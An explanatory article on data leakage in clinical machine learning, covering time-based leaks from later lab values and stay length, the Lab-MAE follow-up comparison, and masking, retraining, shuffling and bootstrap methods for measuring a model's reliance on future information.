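Length of stay is known only once the stay ends, but this can be easy to miss because it often sits beside age and sex in a table. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) represent an intensive care stay as a network that links the patient's visit to each measurement. Their model predicts at 48 hours whether the patient will later die in hospital. When they audited an earlier version, they found that the part describing the visit contained the total length of the intensive care stay. Every patient in the study had stayed at least 48 hours, and among such patients longer stays are associated with death, so the model had information about the outcome from after the prediction time.

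Uddin and colleagues removed the leak and re-evaluated the model on 31,142 stays, but their main figures don't show how much the leak had affected performance. The AUROC for patients from 2020 to 2022 rose from 0.846 to 0.896 because of a change in how the model represents each type of measurement, and neither version contained the leak. Comparing the corrected model with the originally published one wouldn't isolate the leak's effect either, because the revision also dropped medication data and stopped using length of stay as an additional training target.

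In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) predicted which patients with COVID-19 would go to intensive care, with and without an input that showed whether the patient had been on a ventilator. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after they reach intensive care. Without the ventilator input, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care fell from 49% to 17%.

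Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers have to work out how each input relates to the outcome over time. Ranking the inputs by importance can still show which ones to check. In the hypertension model they criticised, five of the six most important inputs were blood-pressure drugs.

Durations cause the same problem elsewhere. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports as having a high risk of bias in their choice of inputs, mainly because they used information from after the prediction time. Seven final models meant for use around catheter insertion or admission included the total time the catheter stayed in, which nobody knows at that point. In one study, this was 21 days for patients with an infection and 7 for the others. A model that runs every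 day could instead use the number of days so far.

### Why "no time machine" is too simple

Developers often summarise this as the "no time machine" rule, meaning a model must not use information from the future. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that preventing leakage takes more nuance. They propose considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, and illustrate appropriate and inappropriate leakage with real clinical models.

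On a plain reading, each of the three terms can change the decision about the evening creatinine. Cadence is how often the model predicts. A model that runs once a day at 08:00 cannot use the 18:00 result that day, while one that runs every hour can use it from 20:00. Perspective is whether the prediction is made at the bedside about what will happen next, or afterwards from a finished record. Applicability is which patients and situations the prediction is for. The evening result may be fine in a model for planning the next day's beds but useless in one that chooses which patients doctors see on the morning round.

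The rule is too lenient about inputs that result from a clinician's suspicion, because it permits the 06:20 blood-culture order even in a model meant to work before anyone suspects an infection.

The rule is too strict for work on finished records. When a researcher estimates a missing morning creatinine value in a closed archive, no decision about the patient depends on the estimate, and ignoring the evening value would only make the dataset less accurate. But a model for the morning round must be trained and tested without the evening value, so the two tasks need separate scores even if they use the same table and algorithm.

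Data from the first task can leak later information into the second. Suppose the researcher's model uses the evening result to fill in a missing 06:00 creatinine as 1.7, and the researcher shares the completed table. Another developer uses the table to train the 08:00 mortality model, first deleting the repeat-creatinine column and filtering everything else by time. The 1.7 remains because it is labelled 06:00, although it depends on a blood sample from ten hours later. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, calls this kind of data preparation a subtler form of leakage than using the later measurement directly.

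In a table with many gaps, this could affect most of the values. Staff measured lactate in only 3.58% of the intensive care hours that Mamandipoor and colleagues studied, so more than 96% of the entries in a complete hourly table would be estimates. Each estimate should count as available only once every result used to calculate it is available, which for the 1.7 is 19:10. The safest course is to refill the gaps from the original measurements for each prediction time, using only what was visible by then. Mamandipoor and colleagues applied this limit when they used their estimates to predict, after the first 12 hours in intensive care, which patients would later need dialysis or a similar treatment. They used no values from after those 12 hours to fill gaps in the laboratory results.

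### Whole records in tests of language models

Later results can also leak into a model's predictions during testing, even if the model wasn't trained on them. This happens when researchers give a language model a patient's whole record and then grade the decision it would have made on an earlier day.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, compared this kind of test with a stepwise one. They divided 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China into 457 decision points, from admission to discharge. At each point, five language models gave a diagnosis and recommended tests and treatment. In one condition the models received only the evidence available by then, and in the other, all the test results and other objective findings from the stay. Neither condition included the clinicians' assessments and plans.

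When the models saw the complete record, 51.2% of their decisions before the final one explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. The share ranged from 21.6% to 83.9% across models. Another language model judged the decisions to produce these figures. Each piece of evidence also had a random code, so the researchers could check the overall figure without a judge by counting the decisions that cited the code of a later result. This gave 52.8%. Both counts miss decisions that were influenced by a later result but did not explicitly refer to it.

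The effect on the score depended on what the researchers compared the decisions with:

| Decisions before the final one | Complete record | Evidence available so far |
|---|---|---|
| Working diagnosis matched the final diagnosis | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Defensible on what was knowable at the time | 41.9% | 69.7% |

The complete-record condition looked slightly better when graded against the final diagnosis, but much worse when graded against the evidence available that day. At admission, one model recommended fewer immediate tests and more treatments when it had the complete record, as though the test results were already in. The percentages for defensible decisions are somewhat uncertain because the judge agreed only weakly with physicians about which decisions were unacceptable. But the same judge scored both conditions, so the difference between them is more reliable than either percentage.

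Chen and colleagues found similar inflation on ASCENT, a public benchmark of teaching cases that reveals each case in stages. Adding the findings from later stages raised the models' F1 score from 0.480 to 0.528 under the benchmark's own scoring.

To build the stepwise condition, the researchers had to decide when each result in the hospital's free-text records had become known. They released each result to the model at the end of the day the hospital reported it. If the timing was uncertain, they used the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it early.

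## The Lab-MAE experiment: laboratory-value prediction with and without follow-up results

Lab-MAE, the model that fills in missing laboratory values, had follow-up measurements among its inputs, like the repeat-creatinine column in the invented table. Restrepo and colleagues compared its accuracy for patients with and without a follow-up, and did the same for XGBoost, a standard method. Both models did clearly worse without a follow-up. The researchers also concluded that Lab-MAE was the more robust of the two, but the evidence for that is weak.

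### What a row contains

The data cover 100 common laboratory tests from MIMIC-IV. Each test has four columns, for a total of 400: the first value, its time, a follow-up value and the time of the follow-up. There are 1,417,738 rows for training and 100,000 for testing.

Each row most likely covers one day of a patient's care. Restrepo and colleagues call the rows stays, but the table has about 2.8 rows for each of the roughly 546,000 hospitalizations in MIMIC-IV, so a row can't be a whole hospital stay. Some of the same researchers organised MIMIC-IV by patient-day for a later model, AID-MAE. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes that model's table, which has 412,365 patient-days from 92,938 intensive care stays, or about 4.4 rows per stay.

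The time a row covers affects how much a follow-up value reveals about the first. A second creatinine from the same evening is usually closer to the morning value than one from five days later. Rows from the same patient also resemble each other, so 100,000 rows provide less independent evidence than 100,000 patients would.

### How Lab-MAE estimates a value

Lab-MAE is a masked autoencoder, a neural network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. During training, the algorithm hides a random selection of the recorded values in each row, and the model estimates them from the rest. For stay A, it might hide the morning creatinine and the potassium on one pass and the evening creatinine on another. A single model therefore learns to estimate any of the tests from whatever else is in the row.

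The part of the model that reads the visible values is the encoder. It turns each value and its time into a list of numbers, then updates each list using the others, in a calculation called attention. In simplified form, the update for entry $i$ is a weighted average:

$$z_i = a_{i1}v_1 + a_{i2}v_2 + \dots + a_{in}v_n$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the lists for the $n$ visible values. The weights $a_{i1}$ to $a_{in}$ add up to 1, and the model calculates them from the entries using what it learned in training. If a patient has no evening creatinine, the encoder has no entry for it, and the remaining entries share the weight. A second part, the decoder, puts a placeholder in each empty position and uses the encoder's output to estimate the missing value. If the evening creatinine predicts the morning one well, the model can learn to give the evening value a large weight.

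Some rows contain many more results than others, but all rows in a batch must have the same length. Xiang and colleagues point out that most earlier models of this type cut every row in a batch to the length of the shortest. This discards the most data from patients with many tests, who are often the sickest. Lab-MAE instead pads the shorter rows with dummy entries and gives these an attention weight of zero.

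The training algorithm reduces the loss, a measure of how far the estimates are from the recorded values. Xiang and colleagues, whose model builds on the same approach, write the loss for one row as:

$$L = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

$V$ is the set of values given to the model, and $H$ is the set the algorithm hid from it. $x_i$ is a recorded value, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's estimate of it. The loss is the average squared error on $V$ plus the average squared error on $H$. Tests that were not performed belong to neither set because they have no true value to compare with an estimate.

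### Results with and without a follow-up

XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Each XGBoost model had a single target, so Restrepo and colleagues trained 100, one for each test, and chose their settings by trying a grid of combinations. To score both methods, they hid one test at a time and compared the estimates with the recorded values.

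They then divided the test samples by whether a follow-up value existed. This is a split comparison, which compares patients who have a follow-up measurement with different patients who do not.

| Method | R², follow-up exists | R², no follow-up | Drop | Drop as a share of the first R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.7391 | 0.6089 | 0.130 | 17.6% |
| Lab-MAE | 0.7661 | 0.6544 | 0.112 | 14.6% |

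Restrepo and colleagues treat follow-up values as possible shortcut features and take the smaller drop as a sign that Lab-MAE handles their absence better. The random masking could have this effect if it also covered the follow-up columns. Lab-MAE would then often have had to estimate a first value without the follow-up, even for patients who had one, whereas an XGBoost model trained on the full table has the follow-up whenever the record contains it.

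### Whether Lab-MAE is more robust

The two groups differ in more than whether they have a follow-up value. A patient without a second creatinine measurement may have gone home, died, or had a normal first result that clinicians saw no reason to repeat. These patients probably also had fewer other tests, so both methods have less data to use. Some of the drop in performance might therefore appear even if neither method used follow-up values.

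The comparison could also understate how much the methods rely on later results. A patient with no repeat haemoglobin may still have a repeat haematocrit, which is closely correlated with it. If the researchers divided the samples only by whether the hidden test had a follow-up, later repeats of other tests still raise the lower scores.

R² can also fall when the errors are no larger but the true values are closer together, as in the earlier example of four patients. Suppose a model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 0.5 in two groups. If the true values in the first group have a standard deviation of 1.0, R² is 1 − 0.25/1.00, or 0.75. If those in the second have a standard deviation of 0.8, R² is 1 − 0.25/0.64, or 0.61. That difference of 0.14 is larger than either drop in the table. This could well have happened here, because doctors often repeat a test when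 the first result is abnormal, so the first values of patients without a repeat may lie closer together.

This problem affects both methods equally because they estimated the same values, so a ratio between them can remove it. The quantity 1 − R² is the share of the variance that a method leaves unexplained, which equals the method's mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values.

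| Method | Unexplained, follow-up exists | Unexplained, no follow-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.2609 | 0.3911 | 1.499 |
| Lab-MAE | 0.2339 | 0.3456 | 1.478 |

Each ratio reflects both the change in the method's squared error and the change in variance between the groups. Dividing 1.499 by 1.478 cancels the variance and leaves about 1.014, whose square root is about 1.007. The factor by which XGBoost's typical error grew was therefore only about 0.7% larger than Lab-MAE's. If Lab-MAE's error was 10% larger in the group without follow-ups, XGBoost's was about 10.8% larger. The calculation is approximate because each reported R² combines 100 tests, but it suggests that the two methods depended almost equally on follow-up values.

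The two drops in R² differ by only 0.019, which might be due to chance. Restrepo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the four scores. A confidence interval for this difference would have to allow for the similarity between rows from the same patient, for example by repeatedly resampling whole patients.

Comparing the methods within each group is more reliable because the patients are the same. Lab-MAE scored higher in both groups, by 0.027 where a follow-up existed and by 0.046 where none did. Its advantage was larger in the group that better resembles real use, when no follow-up exists yet.

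The experiment also shows that a score from the full table can be misleading for a model meant to run before the repeat. Lab-MAE's 0.654 is probably a better guide to its accuracy there than 0.766, but it isn't a direct estimate because it excludes patients who had a repeat. A model that runs on the morning round also has to make predictions for patients who will have a repeat that evening. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from losing the follow-up value. Measuring that would require scoring the same patients with and without the value, either by hiding it from the trained model or by training a second model without it.

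### Why splitting at 2179 does not separate earlier from later care

The researchers split their data at the year 2179. The year is in the future because MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy. All of one patient's dates move by the same random amount, so a 12-hour gap between two blood tests is still 12 hours. But the amount differs between patients, so two people who entered hospital in the same week of 2015 might appear in the database in 2141 and 2183.

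The rows after 2179 therefore don't come from more recent care. Xiang and colleagues split their data at the same year and describe the result as effectively random. A random split can't show whether a model becomes less accurate as treatments, laboratory methods and testing habits change. A patient whose shifted record runs from 2178 to 2180 can also end up on both sides of the split, which would make the test easier. Xiang and colleagues prevented this by keeping each patient in only one set.

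Developers can still make an approximate split by time. For each patient, MIMIC-IV gives one shifted year, called the anchor year, and the actual three-year period it corresponds to. If a patient's anchor year is 2153 and the period is 2014–2016, an admission dated 2155 took place between 2016 and 2018. Uddin and colleagues used these periods to train a model of in-hospital death on patients from 2008–2016 and test it on patients from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. Its AUROC stayed between 0.878 and 0.900 across the test sets, with no sign of a decline.

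The same approach could show whether Lab-MAE stays accurate for later patients. But it wouldn't reveal whether the model relies on follow-up values, because the later patients' rows would contain follow-up columns too.

### Tests linked by arithmetic

High scores on this kind of task can also come from another source, which has nothing to do with time. Laboratories calculate some results from others. One example is the anion gap, which doctors use to look for excess acid in the blood:

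$$\text{anion gap} = \text{sodium} - \text{chloride} - \text{bicarbonate}$$

With a sodium of 140, a chloride of 104 and a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L, the anion gap is 12. Any three of these numbers determine the fourth. Mean corpuscular haemoglobin (MCH), the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell, can also be calculated from other results. It equals the haemoglobin in g/dL times 10, divided by the red-cell count in millions per microlitre, so a haemoglobin of 14.1 and a count of 4.7 give an MCH of 30 picograms.

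Hiding one test at a time leaves the other values in the equation available to the model, which can then score well by recovering a number they already determine. In practice, a laboratory usually runs these tests together on the same sample, so a patient without a sodium result often has no chloride, bicarbonate or anion gap either. The model can't recover sodium this way when the whole panel is missing.

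The results for AID-MAE fit this explanation. Xiang and colleagues also hid one value at a time, and they give the R² for each of 20 common tests. These are some of them:

| Hidden test | R², AID-MAE | R², XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 0.957 | 0.931 |
| Bicarbonate | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| Sodium | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Creatinine | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| Anion gap | 0.898 | 0.825 |
| Potassium | 0.588 | 0.439 |
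| Glucose | 0.573 | 0.542 |
| Magnesium | 0.463 | 0.430 |

The four tests in the anion-gap equation scored far higher than potassium, glucose and magnesium, which are not in the equation. The highest score among all 20 tests, 0.986, was for base excess, which blood gas analysers calculate from other measurements in the same sample.

Arithmetic doesn't explain every high score. Creatinine can't be calculated from the rest of the panel, but it changes slowly, and AID-MAE's rows contain the most recent result from before the day in question, which a model can legitimately use. Arithmetic also can't be the only reason the neural network did better than XGBoost, since the network's largest advantage in the table was on potassium.

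A more realistic test is to hide a whole panel at once. Xiang and colleagues did this with the basic metabolic panel, which they call more challenging than recovering a single value, and AID-MAE again did better than XGBoost. But they list the anion gap and bicarbonate under blood gases. If they hid only the tests listed under the metabolic panel, those two results stayed visible, and their sum equals sodium minus chloride. A model that estimated either sodium or chloride could then calculate the other.

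In the blood-value model described earlier, Mamandipoor and colleagues avoid the problem by withholding all recent blood results, whichever panel they belong to. Lab-MAE's task is easier, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

### Later models from the same researchers

Two later masked autoencoders share researchers with Lab-MAE. Their studies don't repeat the comparison of patients with and without a follow-up, but each handles later results differently.

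AID-MAE replaces the follow-up value with an earlier one. Each row has a day's last result for each test and the most recent result from before that day. Xiang and colleagues chose this layout to match how doctors compare a new result with the previous one. For stay A, the row would contain the 18:00 creatinine of 1.9 and the latest value from an earlier day, if there was one.

This removes later repeats of the test the model has to estimate, but not all later information, because the row also contains hourly vital signs for the whole day. If the day's only potassium result came from a 06:00 sample, the model could estimate it using the patient's blood pressure at 20:00.

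The other model uses later results by design. In *Coefficient of Variation Masking*, Fani, Al Attrach and colleagues (2025) trained it on MIMIC-IV and examined its estimates for 100 common laboratory tests. They state that it fills in a value using both past and future measurements, which gives a richer picture of the patient but leaves it unable to make forward predictions. They intend it for work on finished records, such as filling gaps and reviewing the quality of care, where later results are legitimate input.

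Their description of the training method is less consistent with this. The algorithm hides only a test's value and leaves its name and time visible. Fani and colleagues compare this to a doctor who has ordered a test and is waiting for the result, but the model also has the next day's results, which a doctor in that position wouldn't have.

Fani and colleagues also tested how much the model relied on each patient's history by adding random noise to earlier laboratory values. The average error rose by 9.8% with their new masking method, which hides the most variable tests more often, and by 4.7% with ordinary random masking. They took the larger increase as evidence that the new method makes the model use a patient's history more. Adding the same noise to the later values instead would have shown how much the model relied on follow-up measurements.

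A model that accurately fills in missing laboratory values may not be good at predicting patients' outcomes. In *Labrador*, Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks on 100 million laboratory results to fill in hidden values. Both filled in the values accurately, but neither consistently did better than XGBoost at predicting outcomes.

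## Designing the comparison and reading the gap

To find out how much a model depends on follow-up measurements, a developer has to change the patients, the inputs or the model, then score the predictions again and interpret the difference between the scores.

### Five designs

The split comparison, which Restrepo and colleagues used for Lab-MAE, measures a model's accuracy separately on patients with a follow-up measurement and patients without one. It needs no new training, but the drop in accuracy reflects both the missing follow-up and any other differences between the two groups.

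A second model, trained without follow-up columns, can help to separate the effect of losing follow-up values from the effect of differences between the patients. Suppose the original model's R² falls from 0.75 to 0.60 between the groups, and the second model's falls from 0.58 to 0.50. The second model never used follow-up values, so its drop of 0.08 comes from differences between the patients. The loss of follow-up values then accounts for about 0.07 of the original model's 0.15 drop. This estimate is rough because the spread of the true values also affects R².

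In the masking test, the developer hides the follow-up measurements in the test rows and scores the same trained model again on the same patients. The drop in score measures how much this particular model relies on those measurements.

The retraining test also uses the same patients, but the developer trains a second model without the follow-up measurements and compares its accuracy with the first model's. The drop in accuracy measures how much the follow-up adds to what the same method can achieve without it. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for measuring how much each input matters. A test on one fixed model describes only that model, so a claim about the learning method requires refitting.

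To shuffle the follow-up column, the developer randomly reassigns the evening creatinine values among the patients who have one. Each of these patients still has a repeat test at the original time, but the result now comes from another patient.

The fifth design does the reverse. The developer trains a model on whether and when staff repeated each test, and leaves out the results.

### A worked example of masking and retraining

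Suppose a model estimates the morning creatinine, $y$, from a summary of the other morning tests, $x$, and the follow-up evening creatinine, $z$. All three are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.6 between $y$ and $x$, 0.8 between $y$ and $z$, and 0.5 between $x$ and $z$.

A linear model predicts $ax + bz$. The squared error is smallest when the errors are uncorrelated with both inputs, since any remaining correlation would mean that a different coefficient could do better. This gives two equations:

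$$a + 0.5b = 0.6$$

$$0.5a + b = 0.8$$

The first gives $a = 0.6 - 0.5b$. Substituting this into the second gives $0.3 + 0.75b = 0.8$, so $b = 0.667$ and $a = 0.267$. For a model fitted in this way, R² is the sum of each coefficient times that input's correlation with the target:

$$R^2 = 0.267 \times 0.6 + 0.667 \times 0.8 = 0.69$$

A model trained without the follow-up has only $x$ to work with. Its best coefficient is 0.6, and its R² is 0.6², or 0.36.

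For the masking test, the developer returns to the first model and replaces every evening value with the mean, which is 0. The prediction becomes $0.267x$, with a mean squared error of $1 - 2(0.267)(0.6) + 0.267^2 = 0.75$. The target has a variance of 1, so R² is 0.25.

| | Tested with the follow-up | Tested without the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the follow-up | 0.69 | 0.25 (masking test) |
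| Trained without the follow-up | 0.36 (the model has no place for it) | 0.36 (retraining test) |

The drop from 0.69 to 0.36 reflects information that the evening follow-up held and the other tests didn't, so no model of this kind can recover it at 08:00. The further drop from 0.36 to 0.25 is avoidable and comes from the first model's reliance on the follow-up. That model gave the other tests a weight of only 0.267 because the follow-up already carried much of the same information. Without the follow-up, that weight is too small. The second model uses the correct weight of 0.6.

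In a linear model with standardised inputs, the masking drop is $b^2 = 0.44$, where $b$ is the follow-up's coefficient. The retraining drop is $b^2(1 - r^2) = 0.33$, where $r$ is the correlation between the follow-up and the other tests. The difference, $b^2r^2 = 0.11$, is the extra loss caused by the model's reliance on the follow-up. If the follow-up were uncorrelated with the other tests, the two drops would be equal.

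The masking result also depends on what replaces the hidden value. The best estimate of the evening creatinine from the other tests is $0.5x$. If the developer fills in this estimate instead of the mean, the first model predicts $0.267x + 0.667 \times 0.5x = 0.6x$, and its R² returns to 0.36. The recovery is exact because the model is linear, but for any model, a masking test meant to predict performance on the ward should fill in missing values the same way the live system will.

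### Shuffling the values

If the developer shuffles the evening values among all the patients in this example, the first model's R² falls to −0.20, which is worse than predicting the mean for everyone. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that the expected increase in squared error for a linear model is $2b^2$, twice the masking drop. Half of the increase comes from losing the patient's own value and half from adding another patient's. A hospital that lacks an evening result won't substitute another patient's, so the −0.20 doesn't predict how the model will perform in use. Shuffling can show that a model uses the measured values as well as whether a measurement exists.

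Shuffling also creates impossible patients. It may give someone whose morning results show severe kidney failure a normal evening creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling produces pregnant men. A model has no training data near such cases, so its predictions for them are largely arbitrary.

They showed the effect in a simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 rows. Five inputs had the same true effect on the target, and two of those were strongly correlated. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. Shuffling ranked the inputs correctly in linear models, which extrapolate in a straight line.

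One remedy is to shuffle only among patients whose other results are similar. In the worked example this gives an R² of 0.03. The drop of 0.67 is exactly twice the retraining drop, a relation Hooker and Mentch prove for linear models. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose further restricted methods and report that they reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. Restricted shuffling requires an extra modelling step to estimate which evening values are plausible for each patient.

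### Separating the value from the fact of the test

A model built on whether and when measurements were taken can be reasonable to use in its own right. *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge* studied older people in an emergency department, where staff usually ordered blood tests within minutes but waited at least an hour for the results. The researchers wanted predictors known on arrival or soon after, so their main model included the decision to order laboratory tests and left out the results.

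Comparing models with and without follow-up measurements is only a diagnostic, because nobody knows at prediction time whether a repeat measurement will take place. The developer can train three models for the same patients: one on inputs available at prediction time, one that adds whether and when each repeat occurred, and one that also adds the values. If the second model is much better than the first, deleting the values but keeping a "number of tests" column would not remove the leak. This comparison doesn't test whether a model works before clinicians suspect a problem. To test that, the developer has to cut off the evaluation at the point when clinicians first act.

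The developer can also build the middle model by shuffling the follow-up values among the patients who have them, then training a new model on the shuffled table. Shuffling turns the values into noise but preserves the pattern of who had a repeat measurement. Hooker and Mentch recommend this kind of shuffling and retraining, partly because both models then have the same number of columns, which makes the statistical comparison fairer. Retraining also avoids making a model predict for impossible patients that were absent from its training data.

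### When a drop is misleading

A drop in accuracy after masking can come from the mask itself, a problem examined most closely in research on images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks (2018)* points out that if researchers blank out part of a picture without retraining the model, they can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the altered picture was unlike the training data. Balasubramanian (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adds that the shape of the blanked area can reveal what the picture shows.

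Both faults have equivalents in hospital data. In the training rows, a blank evening creatinine meant that nobody repeated the test, often because the patient was doing well or had gone home. If the developer blanks the column for everyone, a very sick patient can look like one of those patients, and the model may lower its risk estimate as a result. Filling in the mean avoids that signal but can create odd combinations, such as an average evening creatinine beside morning results that indicate kidney failure.

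Randomly hiding values during training prepares a model for single missing values, but perhaps not for the removal of every follow-up at once. Restrepo and colleagues hid 25% of the input values when they trained Lab-MAE. If each follow-up was hidden independently at that rate, a row with ten follow-ups would lose all ten about once in a million passes. The model would then have learned to predict without follow-ups mainly from patients who never had one.

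A control run can measure these effects. The developer replaces the follow-up values with random numbers before training, then runs the usual masking test on the resulting model. The random numbers contain no information about the patients, so any drop in accuracy comes from hiding whether a follow-up test was done or from the mask itself.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, used a similar control outside medicine. They measured how much language models relied on later knowledge when "forecasting" past events. On questions resolved before the models' training data ended, later knowledge accounted for 1.0% to 5.2% of the reasoning behind the predictions, weighted by its influence on them. On questions resolved afterwards, the figure was 0.2% to 0.6%. The models could not have memorised those answers, so this remainder indicates the size of the measure's own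 error.

Duplicate columns can also cause a false alarm when inputs are shuffled one at a time. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated two nearly identical inputs that were unrelated to the target. Their linear model gave one a weight of 0.36 and the other −0.36, so the two cancelled out. Shuffling either input alone broke the cancellation and raised the error, whereas retraining correctly showed that neither input mattered. A table that stores the evening creatinine in two different units could have the same problem.

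### When a drop is too small

The opposite error occurs when other columns stand in for the hidden one. Suppose the table in the worked example also contains an evening urea, another waste product that the kidneys clear. It correlates 0.7 with the morning creatinine, 0.5 with the other morning tests and 0.8 with the evening creatinine. Retraining the linear model with different columns then gives:

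| Follow-ups in the table | R² |
|---|---|
| Evening creatinine and evening urea | 0.70 |
| Evening urea only | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.36 |

Removing both later results lowers the model's score by 0.34. Removing the evening creatinine alone lowers it by only 0.12, which might suggest that the model hardly depends on later results. Hooker and Mentch consider removing related inputs together and retraining the most reliable check they know of. For a prediction at 08:00, this means removing every later value, along with its time, any count of tests and any summary that includes it.

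In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) examined public autism screening datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. The label came from a questionnaire score, and among toddlers it was positive exactly when the score was above 3. Removing the score column would reveal almost nothing about this leakage, because a model can still recompute the score from the ten answers.

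The researchers therefore compared three sets of inputs on the same patients: all the inputs, all except the score, and only background information such as age, sex and family history. With background information alone, their best model reached an AUROC of 0.77. The important comparison removed both the score and everything a model could use to reconstruct it.

A weak model can also hide the problem. Ewald and colleagues show that a model may give an input no importance even though the input is related to the target, for example because training failed to find the relationship. A small drop in a simple model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the table is safe to use with a stronger model.

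### When a drop is legitimate

In the worked example, the right score to report is 0.69 for filling gaps in a closed archive and 0.36 for a model that runs at 08:00. The drop of 0.33 after retraining isn't evidence of a fault in the model.

Removing a column may also remove information that was available in time. For example, a column for the day's last creatinine holds the 18:00 result for stay A, but the morning result for a patient tested only once. If the model predicts at 08:00 whether a patient will die, deleting the column removes the morning result, which the model could legitimately use, along with the 18:00 one. The drop in accuracy then overstates how much the follow-ups contributed. Rebuilding the column from results available by 08:00 gives a fair comparison.

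### How certain the gap is

Ewald and colleagues advise measuring feature importance on patients the model wasn't trained on, because in training data even random noise can appear to matter. The developer also needs to know how much the gap might change with different test patients.

Masking and retraining score the same patients twice, so the developer can subtract the errors patient by patient. In an invented test with four patients:

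| Patient | Squared error with follow-up | Squared error without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Patient 3 is hard to predict either way, so the errors in each column vary widely, but the differences are all close to 0.05. Treating the columns as two unrelated groups gives the mean difference a standard error of about 0.17, which makes the gap look like noise. Using the paired differences reduces the standard error to about 0.01. Four patients are too few for a real test, but pairing has the same advantage in larger samples. A split comparison can't pair the errors because its two groups contain different patients.

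R² and AUROC are calculated from the whole group, so a gap in either can't simply be split into differences for each patient. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test set, works for both. Each time, the developer draws patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many patients as the original, keeping all the rows of each patient drawn. The developer then calculates the two scores being compared on that sample and subtracts one from the other. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval for the gap.

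The draw has to be by patient because rows from the same patient resemble each other. If every patient has three rows and the differences in error correlate 0.5 within a patient, the variance of the mean difference is $1 + (3 - 1) \times 0.5 = 2$ times what it would be for independent rows. An interval that treats the rows as independent is then too narrow and should be about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as wide.

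Bootstrapping the test patients doesn't capture the uncertainty from training. Training again from a different random starting point can produce a different model, and training on different patients would also change it. This uncertainty doesn't affect a claim about one finished model, but it does affect a retraining test, so the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and several splits of the patients.

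The models from different splits share most of their training patients, so their results aren't independent either. Burk and colleagues' software includes a correction that statisticians developed for this problem. If $s^2$ is the variance of the gap across $J$ splits, the corrected squared standard error is:

$$SE^2 = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}\right)s^2$$

Burk and colleagues cite 25 splits, each using 90% of the patients for training, as a recommended setting. The bracket is then 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15. Without the correction it would be 0.04, so the corrected interval is about 1.9 times as wide.

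If a developer examined 100 laboratory tests separately, about five of the 100 gaps would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, even if no follow-up mattered. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the expected share of false positives among the inputs that researchers declare important.

### Varying how much a model relies on an attribute

Masking and retraining compare a model that has the follow-up measurements with one that doesn't. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead built a range of models that differed in how strongly they encoded an attribute. They studied age in chest X-rays. Age can be a real risk factor, so a model that uses it hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut.

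Their main models detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers added a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. By changing the strength and sign of this output's influence on training, they could make the features contain more or less information about age. They trained 125 models, using 25 settings with five random seeds each.

To measure how strongly each model encoded age, Brown and colleagues froze its features and trained a simple predictor of age on them. A small error meant that the features contained a lot of information about age. They measured unfairness by how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If models that encoded age less were consistently fairer, they took this as a sign of shortcut learning.

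They repeated the test after selectively removing patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They also applied it to a model that recognised acne in pictures of skin. A negative correlation in the table means that models with larger age errors were fairer.

| Training data | Difference in mean age, with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
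|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced by age | About none | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

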